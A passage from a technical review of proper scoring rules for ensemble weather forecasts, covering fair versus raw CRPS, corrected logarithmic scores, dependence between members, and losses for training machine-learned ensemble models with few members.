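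Interpolating between the distinct values removed most of the error. Zamo and Naveau recommend interpolating to Bröcker's levels if the software reports which levels it can produce, and to the regular levels if it does not. The raw score is the right choice in both cases, but even its average needs caution when there are fewer than about 30 distinct quantiles.

They then compared two methods of correcting wind forecasts over France. One, quantile regression forests, produces a set of quantiles. The other produces a complete distribution, whose CRPS has an exact formula. At one location, they counted how many of 365 forecasts the first method scored better on. With fewer than about 20 quantiles, the difference between the methods could appear significant, depending on the formula used to estimate the CRPS from the quantiles. With more quantiles, the difference disappeared, so an evaluator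 who requested only ten could have chosen a winner between two equally good methods.

### Fitting a distribution first

Some evaluators fit a smooth curve, usually a normal distribution, to the members and score the curve. Fricker and colleagues mention a framework for decadal climate predictions that recommends doing this with the CRPS. The fit fills the gaps between members, but its mean and spread still come from M values, so part of the sampling error remains. In the normal example, when M is large, the spread with the best CRPS is too small by roughly 1.4/M if the fitted curve is scored, compared with 2/M if the raw members are scored.

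The logarithmic score of the same curve errs in the other direction. With ensemble mean x̄ and variance s² (computed with the divisor M − 1), the score is

½ log(2π) + ½ log s² + (y − x̄)²/(2s²).

The second term rewards a narrow forecast, and the third penalizes an observation that lies far from the mean in units of the spread. The sample variance s² is right on average, but its inverse is not. A sample variance that happens to be half the true value doubles the inverse, while one that is half as large again reduces it only by a third. For normal members with variance σ², the average of 1/s² is

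(M − 1)/(M − 3) × 1/σ².

With five members the penalty is therefore twice as heavy as it should be. The average of log s² is also off, but by an amount that does not depend on σ. Widening the forecast reduces the inflated penalty, so the spread that scores best is larger than the true one. The raw CRPS has the opposite bias, because it gives too little credit for spread.

Siegert and colleagues remove the error by shrinking the penalty and subtracting the remaining constant:

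corrected score = ½ log(2π) + ½ log s² + ((M − 3)/(M − 1)) × (y − x̄)²/(2s²) − ½ [Ψ((M − 1)/2) − log((M − 1)/2) + 1/M].

Ψ is the digamma function, which most scientific software includes. The correction requires at least four members. For five, it halves the penalty and adds 0.035. Without it, a reliable five-member ensemble scores on average 0.56, or almost 40%, higher than the true distribution.

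One study applied the uncorrected and corrected scores to ECMWF forecasts of average summer temperature in Europe for 1981–2010. The forecasts had 51 members, and the study drew smaller ensembles from them. Under the uncorrected score, an ensemble of 29 past summers beat a ten-member ensemble from the forecasting system. The corrected score ranked the forecasting system first at every size. A second test added an artificial error of about 0.15 °C to every member. The uncorrected score still ranked ensembles of more than 20 of these worse members above ensembles of fewer than ten original members, while the corrected score always ranked the originals higher.

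The correction assumes that the members are normally distributed. For heavy-tailed, skewed or two-peaked distributions, it reduces the bias considerably but doesn't remove it. The fair CRPS assumes nothing about the distribution's shape, so it is the safer choice when the members are clearly not normal.

*Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (Leutbecher and Baran, 2024) extends the correction to p quantities with a joint normal distribution. The factor on the penalty becomes (M − p − 2)/(M − 1), so the method needs at least p + 3 members. For a reliable ensemble, the excess in the uncorrected score is about p(p + 3)/(4M) when M is large. With 100 members, the actual excess is 0.01 for one quantity and 0.56 for twelve.

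The bias toward too much spread also grows with the number of quantities. If a forecast of p quantities with M members has the right mean and correlations, the spread that scores best is √((M − 1)/(M − p − 2)) times the true one. With 50 members, this is 2% too large for one quantity and 17% too large for twelve. Under the raw energy score, the best spread is 4% too small in both cases. Anyone who fits a joint normal distribution to many quantities therefore needs the correction even when the ensemble is large enough that the choice between the raw and fair CRPS hardly matters.

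Siegert and colleagues advise against the correction if users will always receive a normal curve fitted to the same number of members, because the uncorrected score then measures the quality of that product. They recommend the correction for comparing ensembles of different sizes, testing new models with few members and tuning a model's settings.

The table matches common purposes to scores.

| Purpose | What the members stand for | Score |
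|---|---|---|
| Report the skill of an ensemble whose users read probabilities from the shares of members | The whole forecast | Raw CRPS or raw energy score at the issued size |
| Develop or compare forecasting systems, including ones with different M | Independent random draws | Fair CRPS or fair energy score |
| Evaluate a set of quantiles | Quantiles at stated levels | Quantile scores at those levels; the raw CRPS if the levels are (i − ½)/M |
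| Report the skill of a fitted curve that users receive | Data for the fit | Ordinary CRPS or logarithmic score of the curve |
| Judge a system through a fitted normal distribution | Independent, roughly normal draws | Corrected logarithmic score, with at least p + 3 members for p quantities |

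## Checking that the members are independent

The fair score is guaranteed to favour the true distribution only if the members are independent. Developers can break this condition without noticing, for instance by starting two forecasts from mirrored initial conditions or by adjusting every member towards the ensemble mean. The fair score can then favour the wrong spread, sometimes more strongly than the raw score does.

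Independence here means independence given what is known at forecast time. All members of a July forecast are warmer than all members of a January forecast, so the members are correlated over a year. This correlation is not a problem, because the predictive distribution also changes with the season. A problem arises when one member's departure from the predictive distribution carries information about another's.

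### What the pair term measures

Let X₁ and X₂ be two different members as issued, and X and X' two independent draws from the distribution F that each member follows on its own. The CRPS of F contains E|X − X'|, but the fair score can only average the distances between the members it receives, so it estimates E|X₁ − X₂|. Roberts calls the difference Δ:

Δ = E|X₁ − X₂| − E|X − X'|.

For a fixed observation y, the two scores then have the expected values

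fair: CRPS(F, y) − Δ/2

raw: CRPS(F, y) + E|X − X'|/(2M) − ((M − 1)/(2M)) Δ.

Members that share an error lie closer together than independent draws would, so Δ is negative and the fair score is too high. If the members are instead farther apart than independent draws would be, Δ is positive and the fair score is too low. Dependence distorts the raw score less because Δ has a smaller weight in it, half as large when there are two members.

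In the normal example with a true standard deviation of 1, suppose that the members have standard deviation σ and that every pair has correlation ρ. The mean pair distance changes by the factor √(1 − ρ), and the fair CRPS has its lowest expected value at

σ = √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)).

A correlation of 0.2 between members moves the best σ to 0.82, which is about the same error as the raw score gives with ten independent members. A correlation of −0.2 moves it to 1.22. Dividing the pair term by √(1 − ρ) would restore the correct optimum if ρ were known.

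### Exchangeable is not the same as independent

Members are exchangeable if their labels carry no information, but exchangeable members may still be correlated. The 2008 formula of Ferro and colleagues, which predicts the raw CRPS at another ensemble size, assumes only exchangeability. Their proof relies on every pair of members having the same expected distance, whatever that distance is. Leutbecher gives the result for an infinite ensemble and adds that scores adjusted this way are also known as fair scores. The adjusted scores are fair if the members are independent, but they may not be if the members are correlated, even though the prediction still holds.

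In the normal example with ρ = 0.5, the fair CRPS predicts the score at other ensemble sizes, but it is better (lower) for a distribution that is much too narrow. With σ = 1, the correct value, it averages 0.729 whether the ensemble has two members or fifty. With σ = 0.58, it averages 0.691, again at every size.

If members share a common error, even infinitely many of them would sample a distribution narrower than F and shifted by that error. The fair CRPS correctly estimates the score of that distribution. Exchangeable members are therefore enough for a developer to estimate how a 50-member version of the same system would score, but checking whether each member follows the right distribution requires independent members.

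### Two yes-or-no examples

Ferro extended his definition of fairness to exchangeable members. For a given dependence between members, the expected score must still be best when P, the probability that any one member predicts an event, equals Q, the event's true probability. If all members are copies of one forecast, the ensemble effectively has one member, and no useful fair score exists.

Weaker dependence can be just as bad. Ferro takes two members that both predict the event with probability Pᶜ, where c is a constant above 1 and equals 2 if the members are independent. He shows that for every other c, a fair score must ignore the forecast. The slope of the expected score at P = Q is a sum of four terms, in Q⁰, Q¹, Qᶜ⁻¹ and Qᶜ, and it must be zero for every Q. When c = 2, the terms in Q¹ and Qᶜ⁻¹ have the same power and can cancel. Otherwise every coefficient must be zero, so the score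 does not depend on the members.

Suppose two members each predict an event with probability P, and both predict it with probability P^c, where c = 2 if they are independent. If c = 1.5 and the event happens 25% of the time, members with the correct P of 0.25 both predict it 12.5% of the time, twice as often as independent members would. Their fair Brier score averages 0.250, but members with P = 0.11 get a better average of 0.231 (lower is better).

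In Ferro's other example the correlation ρ between any two members is a known constant that does not change with P. If i of the M members predict the event, the score

raw Brier score − (1 + ρM/(1 − ρ)) × i(M − i)/(M²(M − 1))

is fair. With ρ = 0 it is the fair Brier score. With two members and ρ = 0.5, an ensemble that splits one against one scores −0.5, which is better than the 0 for two correct members. This looks odd, but such members split only half as often as independent ones, and the bonus makes up for the missing splits.

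The correction relies on ρ being constant. In the example with c = 1.5, the correlation is 0.33 when P = 0.25 and 0.47 when P = 0.81, so no single ρ would fit. Ferro warns that estimating ρ from the ensemble being evaluated makes the score unfair again. Forecasters rarely state how their members depend on one another, so he considers the ordinary fair score worth computing whenever users will treat the members as a random sample, even if independence is doubtful.

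### Where dependence comes from

For years ECMWF made the starting conditions for its 50 ensemble members from 25 perturbations. It added each perturbation to the central estimate for one member and subtracted it for the next, so members 1 and 2 started on opposite sides of that estimate, while members 1 and 3 had unrelated perturbations.

If two members are mirrored about the centre, each at distance d from it, and the observation lies at distance e, the fair CRPS is e − d, or zero if d is larger. Increasing the spread therefore never worsens the score. In the normal example, a mirrored pair with the right spread averages 0.33, far below the true distribution's 0.56, and doubling the spread lowers the average to 0.19.

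Real forecasts are less extreme, because ECMWF also adds other perturbations and the chaotic atmosphere gradually destroys the symmetry. The number of members also matters, because only 25 of the 1,225 pairs in a 50-member ensemble are mirrored, while in a two-member test on members 1 and 2 the only pair is mirrored.

Leutbecher tested two-member forecasts of tropical wind, once with members 1 and 2 and once with members 1 and 3. In the slides for *Ensemble size*, the plotted range of raw score differences between model versions is 0.02 m/s higher for the mirrored pair, while the range of fair differences is the same for both pairs. If all the versions had mirrored members, much of the effect of mirroring would cancel in these differences, but it would not cancel in a comparison with a system whose members are independent.

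Leutbecher, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble forecasting at ECMWF*, planned to abandon the mirroring, partly so that they could use fair scores on small test ensembles. Slides from ECMWF (2024) show the replacement, which gives each of the 50 members a separate perturbation.

**Shared starting states.** *GenCast* reports the raw score because it reuses a fixed set of starting conditions, which makes members that start from the same state dependent. Ben Bouallégue, Ferro and colleagues (2019) measured a related effect in *Predictive verification for the design of partially exchangeable multi-model ensembles*. They combined forecasts from one model on an 18 km and a 29 km grid, and used two members from each grid to estimate the score of an ensemble with 40 from each. The estimate was unbiased when the two sets of members had different starting states, but clearly biased up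 to day 6 when every 18 km member shared its starting state with a 29 km member.

The bias comes from the pairs with one member from each grid. With two matched members per grid, two of the four such pairs share a starting state, but with 40 per grid, only 40 of the 1,600 do. A small sample therefore makes the two sets look more alike than they are, which reduces the pair term and raises the score.

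Rasp and colleagues rejected the fair score for *WeatherNext 3* partly because its members come from separately trained networks. *Sonny-ENS* uses the fair score for 51 members from three trained networks, 17 from each. Members from the same network start from the same state and differ only in which parts of the network are randomly switched off at each step.

If the predictive distribution is an equal mixture of the three networks, two independent draws come from the same network 33.3% of the time. Two different members chosen at random from the 51 share a network 32% of the time, so the violation of independence is slight. It would be serious in an ensemble with one member from each network, because no two members would share a network.

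**Joint post-processing.** Many forecasters correct a weather model's output with a statistical method or a neural network before issuing a forecast. If the method uses the whole ensemble to correct each member, the corrected members depend on one another even if the original ones did not.

### Why joint calibration produces too much spread

Roberts demonstrates this with a forecast that needs no correction. On each occasion, the weather has a predictable part with standard deviation 1. The observation and every member add their own independent noise, also with standard deviation 1, so the ensemble is perfectly reliable. A common calibration method then replaces each member xₖ with

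a + b x̄ + c (xₖ − x̄),

where x̄ is the ensemble mean. The factor b scales the mean and c scales the members' distances from it. The right setting is a = 0 and b = c = 1, which leaves the forecast alone. Roberts instead worked out the settings that minimize each score. The variance ratio in the table is the total variance of the members over many occasions divided by that of the observations, and it should be 1.

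| Members M | Spread–error ratio, raw CRPS minimized | Variance ratio, raw CRPS minimized | Spread–error ratio, fair CRPS minimized | Variance ratio, fair CRPS minimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 2.45 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

With three members, minimizing the fair CRPS multiplies the members' distances from the ensemble mean by 2.37. The expected fair CRPS falls from 0.564 to 0.446, an apparent gain of 21%. Applying the same b and c to an infinitely large ensemble gives an expected CRPS of 0.725, which is 29% worse than no calibration.

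The gain exists because each member is part of the mean it is pushed away from. In an ensemble of M, the variance of a member's distance from x̄ is only (M − 1)/M of the noise variance. After scaling by c, this distance contributes (M − 1)/M × c² times the noise variance to the variance of the distance between a member and the observation. The difference between two members does not involve x̄, so c scales it in full. The fair score therefore gives full credit for the extra spread but penalizes only part of it (two thirds for three members), which makes the best c too large. In terms of Δ, pushing the members away from a common point makes them negatively correlated, so they lie farther apart than independent draws from the same distribution.

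For two members the best c does not exist, because two members always lie on opposite sides of their own mean, like the mirrored pair, and widening always lowers the score. For three or more, Roberts's formulas give a spread–error ratio of

√(M(M + 1)/((M − 1)(M − 2))),

which does not depend on how predictable the weather is or how much spread the original ensemble had. When Roberts halved the members' noise, so that the original forecast had too little spread, minimizing the fair score with three members again gave 2.45.

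The raw score instead reduces the credit for spread by the same factor, (M − 1)/M, that limits the penalty, so the spread–error ratio is exactly 1. But neither score is fair here. Under both, b is M/(M + 1), or 0.75 with three members, because the mean of a few members contains sampling noise and shrinking it reduces its error. This b is too small for a reliable forecast, and the calibrated members vary too little from one occasion to the next, with 69% of the observed variance.

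Roberts considers the raw score a possible compromise when the weather is highly predictable and no method that enforces reliability is available. With ten members and a predictable part twice as large as the noise, minimizing the raw score gives a variance ratio of 0.96. When the predictable part is half as large as the noise, as it may be in forecasts several weeks ahead, the ratio is 0.84.

### The test on temperature forecasts

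Roberts then trained two neural networks to correct ECMWF forecasts of weekly mean temperature near the ground, up to six weeks ahead. Both had the same design, input fields and training loss, the fair CRPS. The ensemble transformer, an existing method, shares information between members by adding to each one a weighted combination of all members' deviations from the ensemble mean. The trajectory transformer, which Roberts introduced, processes each member separately and shares information only between the weeks of that member's forecast.

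Roberts trained each network on nine-member forecasts from 1959 to 2017, once with all nine members and once with three chosen at random for each training batch. Roberts then tested the networks on later years.

The ensemble transformer trained on nine members had a slightly lower fair CRPS than the trajectory transformer, but its spread was about 20% larger than its error. Trained on three members, it had a much lower fair CRPS and a spread–error ratio of 2.8, with spread and error both around ten times those of the uncorrected forecasts. The formula for the simple calibration gives ratios of 1.27 for nine members and 2.45 for three, close to those of the ensemble transformer, although the network's adjustments are far more complicated. The trajectory transformer had a ratio near 1 and almost identical results with three and nine training members.

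Roberts also applied the networks trained on nine members to 100-member forecasts. Both networks removed large average temperature errors, especially over land, so he also scored the forecasts as departures from their own long-run averages. With nine members, the ensemble transformer then appeared to beat both the uncorrected forecasts and the trajectory transformer from week 2 to week 6, but with 100 members it scored worse than the uncorrected forecasts. The trajectory transformer's results hardly depended on the number of members.

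The 100-member test had only 24 start dates, compared with 288 for the nine-member test, so its regional results are less certain. The trajectory transformer improved the forecasts little once the average errors were removed, and it made the first week slightly worse. Roberts presents it as evidence that a correction can work the same way at every ensemble size, not as a system ready for operational use.

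### Checks to run

The most direct check is to change one member's input and rerun the post-processing with the same random numbers. If any other member's output changes, the members are dependent by construction. This test detects joint post-processing but not shared starting states or mirrored perturbations, so an evaluator also needs to know how the original members were generated.

Ben Bouallégue and colleagues offer two conditions to check on stored forecasts from a single model. Averaged over many dates, every member should have the same absolute error, and every pair of members should be equally far apart. Mirrored members fail the second condition if members 1 and 2, a mirrored pair, are farther apart than members 1 and 3. Members with different versions of the model's physics may fail both conditions, because each version has its own bias. Members that all share one error still pass,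 because these are conditions for exchangeability, not independence.

If a method corrects members together, a test for independence has to vary the number of members M before the correction. Random subsets of the corrected members can't reveal dependence, because their average fair CRPS is the same at every size even when the members are correlated. Running the correction separately on 3, 9 and 100 original members shows whether the score and the spread change with M, as they did for the ensemble transformer.

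Every fair score should be reported with the spread–error ratio, but the ratio is not enough. Dirkson and Buehner propose three other comparisons over many forecasts: the mean of the members with the mean of the truth, the variance of the members with the variance of the truth, and the correlation between two members with the correlation between a member and the truth. The values for Roberts's three-member example are as follows.

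| Statistic | Original reliable forecast | Calibrated with the raw CRPS | Calibrated with the fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread–error ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.45 |
| Variance ratio | 1.00 | 0.69 | 2.25 |
| Correlation between two members | 0.50 | 0.32 | −0.25 |
| Correlation between a member and the observation | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The problem with the forecast calibrated with the raw CRPS shows up in the variance ratio but not in the spread–error ratio. After calibration with the fair CRPS, the members are negatively correlated with one another, although each is positively correlated with the observation. A mismatch between these two correlations does not prove that the members are dependent, because independent members with too little spread also produce one.

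If the dependence fades as M grows, as in Roberts's calibration, a larger ensemble reduces its effect on the score, and the score is most reliable when computed at the ensemble size that users will receive. Adding members will not remove an error that they all share, or make the fair score favour the right distribution.

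## Training a model on the score with few samples

The raw score's bias towards narrow forecasts is most harmful when developers use the score as a training loss, because it pushes the model towards the wrong spread at every training step. When they use the score to rank systems, the bias may lead them to pick the wrong one if two scores are close.

A network that produces ensembles takes the current state of the atmosphere and a set of random numbers as inputs, and each new set of random numbers gives another member. In one training step, the network makes M forecasts from the same past date, and the training program scores the M members against the weather that followed. The program then calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would change the score, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the score. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, trained an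 ECMWF weather model in about 400,000 such steps before a final fine-tuning stage. Each date has only one outcome, so the network has to learn the predictive distribution from the average over many dates.

Each additional member increases the memory that a training step needs, because the program normally keeps the intermediate results of all M runs until it has calculated the gradients. Developers also train on chains of forecasts, in which each six-hour forecast becomes the input for the next, and longer chains need more memory. In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) trained an NVIDIA model with about 710 million weights, which was so large that they had to split each run across several graphics processors. The first stage used 16 members for each of 16 dates and four processors per run, for a total of 1,024 processors over 78 hours. For chains of four steps, they reduced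 the number of members to two. Lang and colleagues used four members on a grid of about 110 km and two on a grid of about 30 km to limit the computing resources needed.

### The wrong target under the raw loss

Training on the raw CRPS pushes a model towards the spread with the best expected raw score. For a normal outcome, that spread is 0.38 times the true spread with two members per date, and even with 16 members it is only 0.89 times the true spread.

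More training data does not fix this. Additional dates locate the minimum of the expected loss more precisely, but that minimum is still at the wrong spread. Running the trained model with more members does not help either, because even a thousand members would still come from a distribution with 38% of the right spread.

### The member that costs nothing

The fair loss has the right minimum on average, but it can leave a member unconstrained. Suppose that two of three members equal the observation y and the third is at a distance d from it. The average distance to the observation is d/3. Two of the three pairs are a distance d apart and the other pair is a distance 0 apart, so the double sum over ordered pairs is 4d. Dividing it by 2M(M − 1) = 12 also gives d/3, so the fair CRPS is d/3 − d/3 = 0, whether the third member is 1 degree or 1,000 degrees away. The same cancellation occurs for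 any M when all members but one equal the observation.

Exact equality is rare, but a milder form of the problem affects ordinary training steps, because the outermost members often don't affect the fair score. If both members of a two-member ensemble are too warm, the training step corrects only the cooler one. If the observation lies between them, the step corrects neither.

The true distribution still has the best expected score, but individual training steps can become erratic. Bonev and colleagues found that the fair loss sometimes made training unstable, but only early on. They attribute this to the unconstrained member, so they began with the raw loss and 16 members and switched to the fair loss later.

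Lang and colleagues also note that reduced precision can make the problem more likely. Developers commonly store numbers in 16 bits or fewer to save memory and time. These formats have only a few significant digits, which is probably why a member and the observation are more often exactly equal.

### The almost fair CRPS

Lang and colleagues' remedy is to mix a little of the raw score into the fair one:

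almost fair CRPS = α × fair CRPS + (1 − α) × raw CRPS,

with α between 0 and 1. The raw score gives (M − 1)/M of the fair score's credit for spread, so the mixture gives 1 − (1 − α)/M of it. With α = 0.95 and two members, this factor is 0.975.

Because 2.5% of the credit is missing, the free member now incurs a small penalty. If two members both lie above the observation, moving the farther one outward by one unit raises the loss by 0.0125, compared with 0.25 under the raw loss and 0 under the fair loss.

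The drawback is that the best-scoring forecast is slightly too narrow. For a normal forecast with the right centre and a credit factor k, the best spread is k/√(2 − k²) times the true spread. The table gives this ratio for several values of α.

| α | Best σ with 2 members | Best σ with 4 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw) | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
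| 1 (fair) | 1 | 1 |

When α is near 1, the shortfall is about 2(1 − α)/M, so with two members the best spread is close to α. The loss has the same optimum as a raw loss with M/(1 − α) members. For α = 0.95, that is 40 members when M = 2 and 80 when M = 4.

A forecast with 95% of the correct spread has an expected CRPS only 0.06% worse than the best. The effect on the tails is larger if the network can choose the shape of its distribution. With α = 0.95 and two members, the optimal forecast then omits the outer 1.25% of the true distribution at each end. This leaves 92% of the standard deviation for a normal distribution, but only 87% for an exponential distribution, a crude model of rainfall amounts, because its long upper tail accounts for much of the variance.

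Lang and colleagues used α = 0.95 because they wanted a value close to 1, so that the score would remain almost fair. Both of the models they describe have this setting, so their results cannot show how the spread depends on α. They also rearranged the formula for the computer. Subtracting the pair term from the distance term loses accuracy in low precision, so their program adds up one contribution for each pair of members,

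|xⱼ − y| + |xₖ − y| − (1 − (1 − α)/M) |xⱼ − xₖ|,

which is never negative.

Another way to deal with the unconstrained member is to add a second term to the loss. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* does this in a version of its ATLAS model family trained on the fair CRPS with two members. The added term is also a fair CRPS, but it scores the strengths of the waves of different lengths that make up a weather map. According to the paper, this spectral term keeps training stable without mixing in the raw score. The term likely works because a member with an absurd value at one place also has the wrong wave strengths.

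*Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) uses an almost fair loss with two members and gives the network 32 random numbers for the entire map. With so few random inputs, the network has little freedom to vary the forecast in one place independently of the rest.

*Sonny-ENS* uses the plain fair CRPS with two members, in 16-bit precision. The network first learns to make single forecasts without randomness, then trains on the fair loss. FourCastNet 3 also switched to the fair loss only after a first stage of training. The fair loss may therefore be safe once the forecasts are already reasonable, but neither paper tests the timing separately.

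### The spread of the trained models

All these networks produce each member separately, so the fair loss does not have the fault that Roberts found in a network that shares information between members. The table compares the networks' training choices with their measured spread.

| Source | Members per date in training | Loss | Spread–error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | 4 or 2 | Almost fair, α = 0.95 | Above 1 outside the tropics for several variables |
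| Bonev and colleagues | 16, then 2, then 4 | Raw, then fair | Above 1 in the first day, below 1 from 24 to 200 hours, then approaching 1 |
| *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* | 2 | Fair, with spectral term | Below 1 |
| *Sonny-ENS* | 2 | Fair | 0.99 on average over days 1 to 10 |
| *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* | 2 | Almost fair | Near 1 for most variables, below 1 for rain and radar reflectivity |

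The ratios have no simple relationship to the loss, because a forecast's spread also depends on the starting conditions and on how errors grow over many steps.

AIFS-CRPS has too much spread, although its loss is lowest when the spread is slightly too small. During training, all its members started from the same state, but the test forecasts started from ECMWF's perturbed states. Lang and colleagues think these perturbations are the likely cause, since some of them are meant to make the physics-based ensemble reliable, and AIFS-CRPS has smaller errors than that ensemble. In their first tests, changing the size of the perturbations improved the match between spread and error. The excess spread is therefore weak evidence about the loss, and could mask a small deficit caused by α.

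FourCastNet 3, by contrast, does not perturb its starting state. Bonev and colleagues suggest that this may explain why it has less spread than the ECMWF ensemble at the start.

Another feature of its training could have widened the spread. In the last stage, two of the four members received the other two's random numbers with the signs reversed, which made the members dependent. If the network's output changed in proportion to the random numbers, two of the six pairs would be mirror images, and the expected fair loss in the normal example would then be lowest at 1.36 times the true spread. Any effect was probably much smaller, because real networks do not respond so simply and the stage had only 4,380 steps at a low learning rate. But it would have been in the same direction as the excess spread on the first day.

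The ATLAS results are harder to explain by the starting conditions, because two other versions of the model, trained with different generative methods, both had more spread than the CRPS version. According to the paper, the term that reduces the error gives a stronger signal during training than the term that increases the spread, so the model settles with too little spread even though the loss has its minimum elsewhere.

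The normal example gives this idea some support. Shifting the forecast's centre by 0.1 raises the expected CRPS by 0.0028, whereas making its spread too small by 0.1 raises it by only 0.0015, about half as much. This lower sensitivity could slow the adjustment of the spread, but it does not move the minimum, so in principle longer training should reduce the shortfall. *Sonny-ENS* makes the explanation less convincing. It uses the same loss and the same number of members, without perturbed starting states, yet its ratio stays close to 1, between 0.987 and 0.996 for five upper-air variables at every lead time.

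Part of that success may come from the differences between its three networks, which add spread, and from its training on chains of up to 72 hours. ATLAS does not fine-tune on chains.

*U-Cast* (2026) describes an ensemble built in a similar way, but with a different result. Its members come from four large networks, with parts of each network switched off at random. Its 50-member forecasts have too little spread at short and medium range for surface wind, sea-level pressure and the height of pressure surfaces. For temperature near the ground, their spread is about the same as that of the ECMWF ensemble.

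For rain and radar reflectivity, the regional model's ensemble is too narrow despite the almost fair loss. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* attributes this to rare, intense storms, which are hard to calibrate. The loss may also contribute, since it removes more of the spread from distributions with long tails. If α was 0.95, the exponential example suggests that the loss alone could reduce the spread by as much as 13%. A diffusion version of the model was too narrow for many more variables.

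### Fair energy scores as losses

*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (July 2026) tested whether losses that score several places together can match the CRPS. It trained three versions of AIFS-CRPS on a grid of about 110 km. The first used the almost fair CRPS with α = 0.95. The second used the fully fair energy score, applied to the whole map of one variable at a time. The third used a fair energy score for each grid point together with its neighbours, plus a tenth of the whole-map score.

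All three had broadly similar skill when their eight-member forecasts were scored with the fair CRPS. Outside the tropics, their skill did not differ noticeably. In the tropics, the neighbourhood score did best and the whole-map score did somewhat worse than the other two.

Fully fair energy scores can therefore train a good weather model without mixing in any of the raw score. They can still leave a member unconstrained: if all the others equal the observed map, the last one can be any map without changing the score. But the others would have to match the observation at all 40,320 grid points at once, whereas under the CRPS a match at one point is enough to leave the last member unconstrained at that point. The study changed the score and the degree of fairness together, so it does not isolate the effect of α.

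Fair energy scores also work as training losses outside weather forecasting. Dong, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Score-Based Stochastic Closure Modeling via Offline Indirect Learning and Online Data Assimilation*, simulate two-dimensional turbulence on a grid too coarse for small eddies. A network supplies a random estimate of the eddies' effect, called a closure. They have no direct data on the closure, so they start n simulations from the same recorded flow, run them for 0.4 seconds of simulated time, and use the fair energy score to compare the resulting flows with two later records. The score treats all the points of both later flows as one vector, so the loss also measures whether the two flows are consistent with each other.

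The closure's random numbers are correlated in time within each simulation, because eddies persist. They are independent between simulations, so the loss is unbiased, and changing the number of simulations changes its noise but not its expected value. Training also includes a separate penalty on rough closure fields, which can shift the optimum even when the score itself is fair.

### Bias and gradient noise

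Each training step follows the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. With few members per date, the gradient can be biased, meaning that its average over all dates and random draws is wrong, and noisy, meaning that individual gradients scatter around that average. Using more dates reduces the noise but not the bias.

In the normal example, the slope of the loss with respect to σ should average zero when the spread is already right. With two members, it averages 0.28 under the raw loss, 0.014 under the almost fair loss with α = 0.95, and zero under the fair loss. The fair loss's slope has a standard deviation of 0.55 for a single date, which falls to 0.017 when the slope is averaged over 1,000 dates. The same averaging leaves the raw loss's mean slope at 0.28, which pushes the model toward a spread that is too narrow.

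Adding ensemble members reduces both bias and noise under the raw and almost fair losses, but only noise under the fair loss, which is already unbiased.

Each member takes one run of the network, so extra members are worthwhile only if they help training more than using the same runs for other dates would. The table shows the noise in the slope of the fair loss for a single date, and the variance for a fixed total number of runs, relative to the variance with two members.

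| Members M | Standard deviation for one date | Relative variance for the same number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 1.84 |

For a fixed number of runs, three or four members are slightly better than two, but 16 are clearly worse, because the slope varies from date to date even with infinitely many members. The calculation is for a single quantity and one parameter, and a large network may behave differently. Still, it suggests that training on two members, as memory limits often require, loses little precision if the loss is fair and the saved runs are used for additional dates.

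Some developers accept more noise to avoid bias. Tracing the effect of each network weight through every call to the network during a simulation takes a lot of computation, so Dong and colleagues do it only at randomly selected time steps and rescale the results to make up for the omitted steps. The slope estimate is noisier but still right on average.

### Detecting a model that is too narrow

The training loss does not reliably show whether a model has too little spread. If developers train on the raw CRPS with two members and monitor the same score on unseen dates, the score improves as the model's spread narrows from the true value to 0.38 of it. The fair CRPS on those dates gets worse as the spread narrows.

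The most direct check is the spread–error ratio, which should be computed separately for each variable and lead time, using an ensemble of perhaps 50 members on dates outside the training period.

A rank histogram can reveal missing tails that change the ratio only modestly. If the network omits the outer 1.25% at each end, as the almost fair loss allows with two members and α = 0.95, the observation lies above all 50 members 3.2% of the time instead of 2.0%, and both ends of the histogram are about 60% too high.

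It is easiest to check whether the loss is responsible at the first forecast step, with all members starting from the same state as in training. Later steps also include error growth, and perturbed starting states add spread that can hide a narrow model, as they may in AIFS-CRPS. The normal example gives an approximate value to expect at the first step, such as 0.38 for the raw loss with two members or 0.95 for the almost fair loss with α = 0.95.

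A stronger test is to change M by continuing to train two copies of the model, one with two members and one with four. If the raw loss caused the narrow spread, the four-member copy's forecasts should become clearly wider. Under the fair loss, the number of members should make no lasting difference, so a spread that stays too narrow must have another cause. One candidate is overfitting, in which the network memorizes its training dates and becomes too confident about new ones. Overfitting leaves the ratio close to 1 on the training years and lower on later years, whereas a biased loss makes the forecasts too narrow on both.
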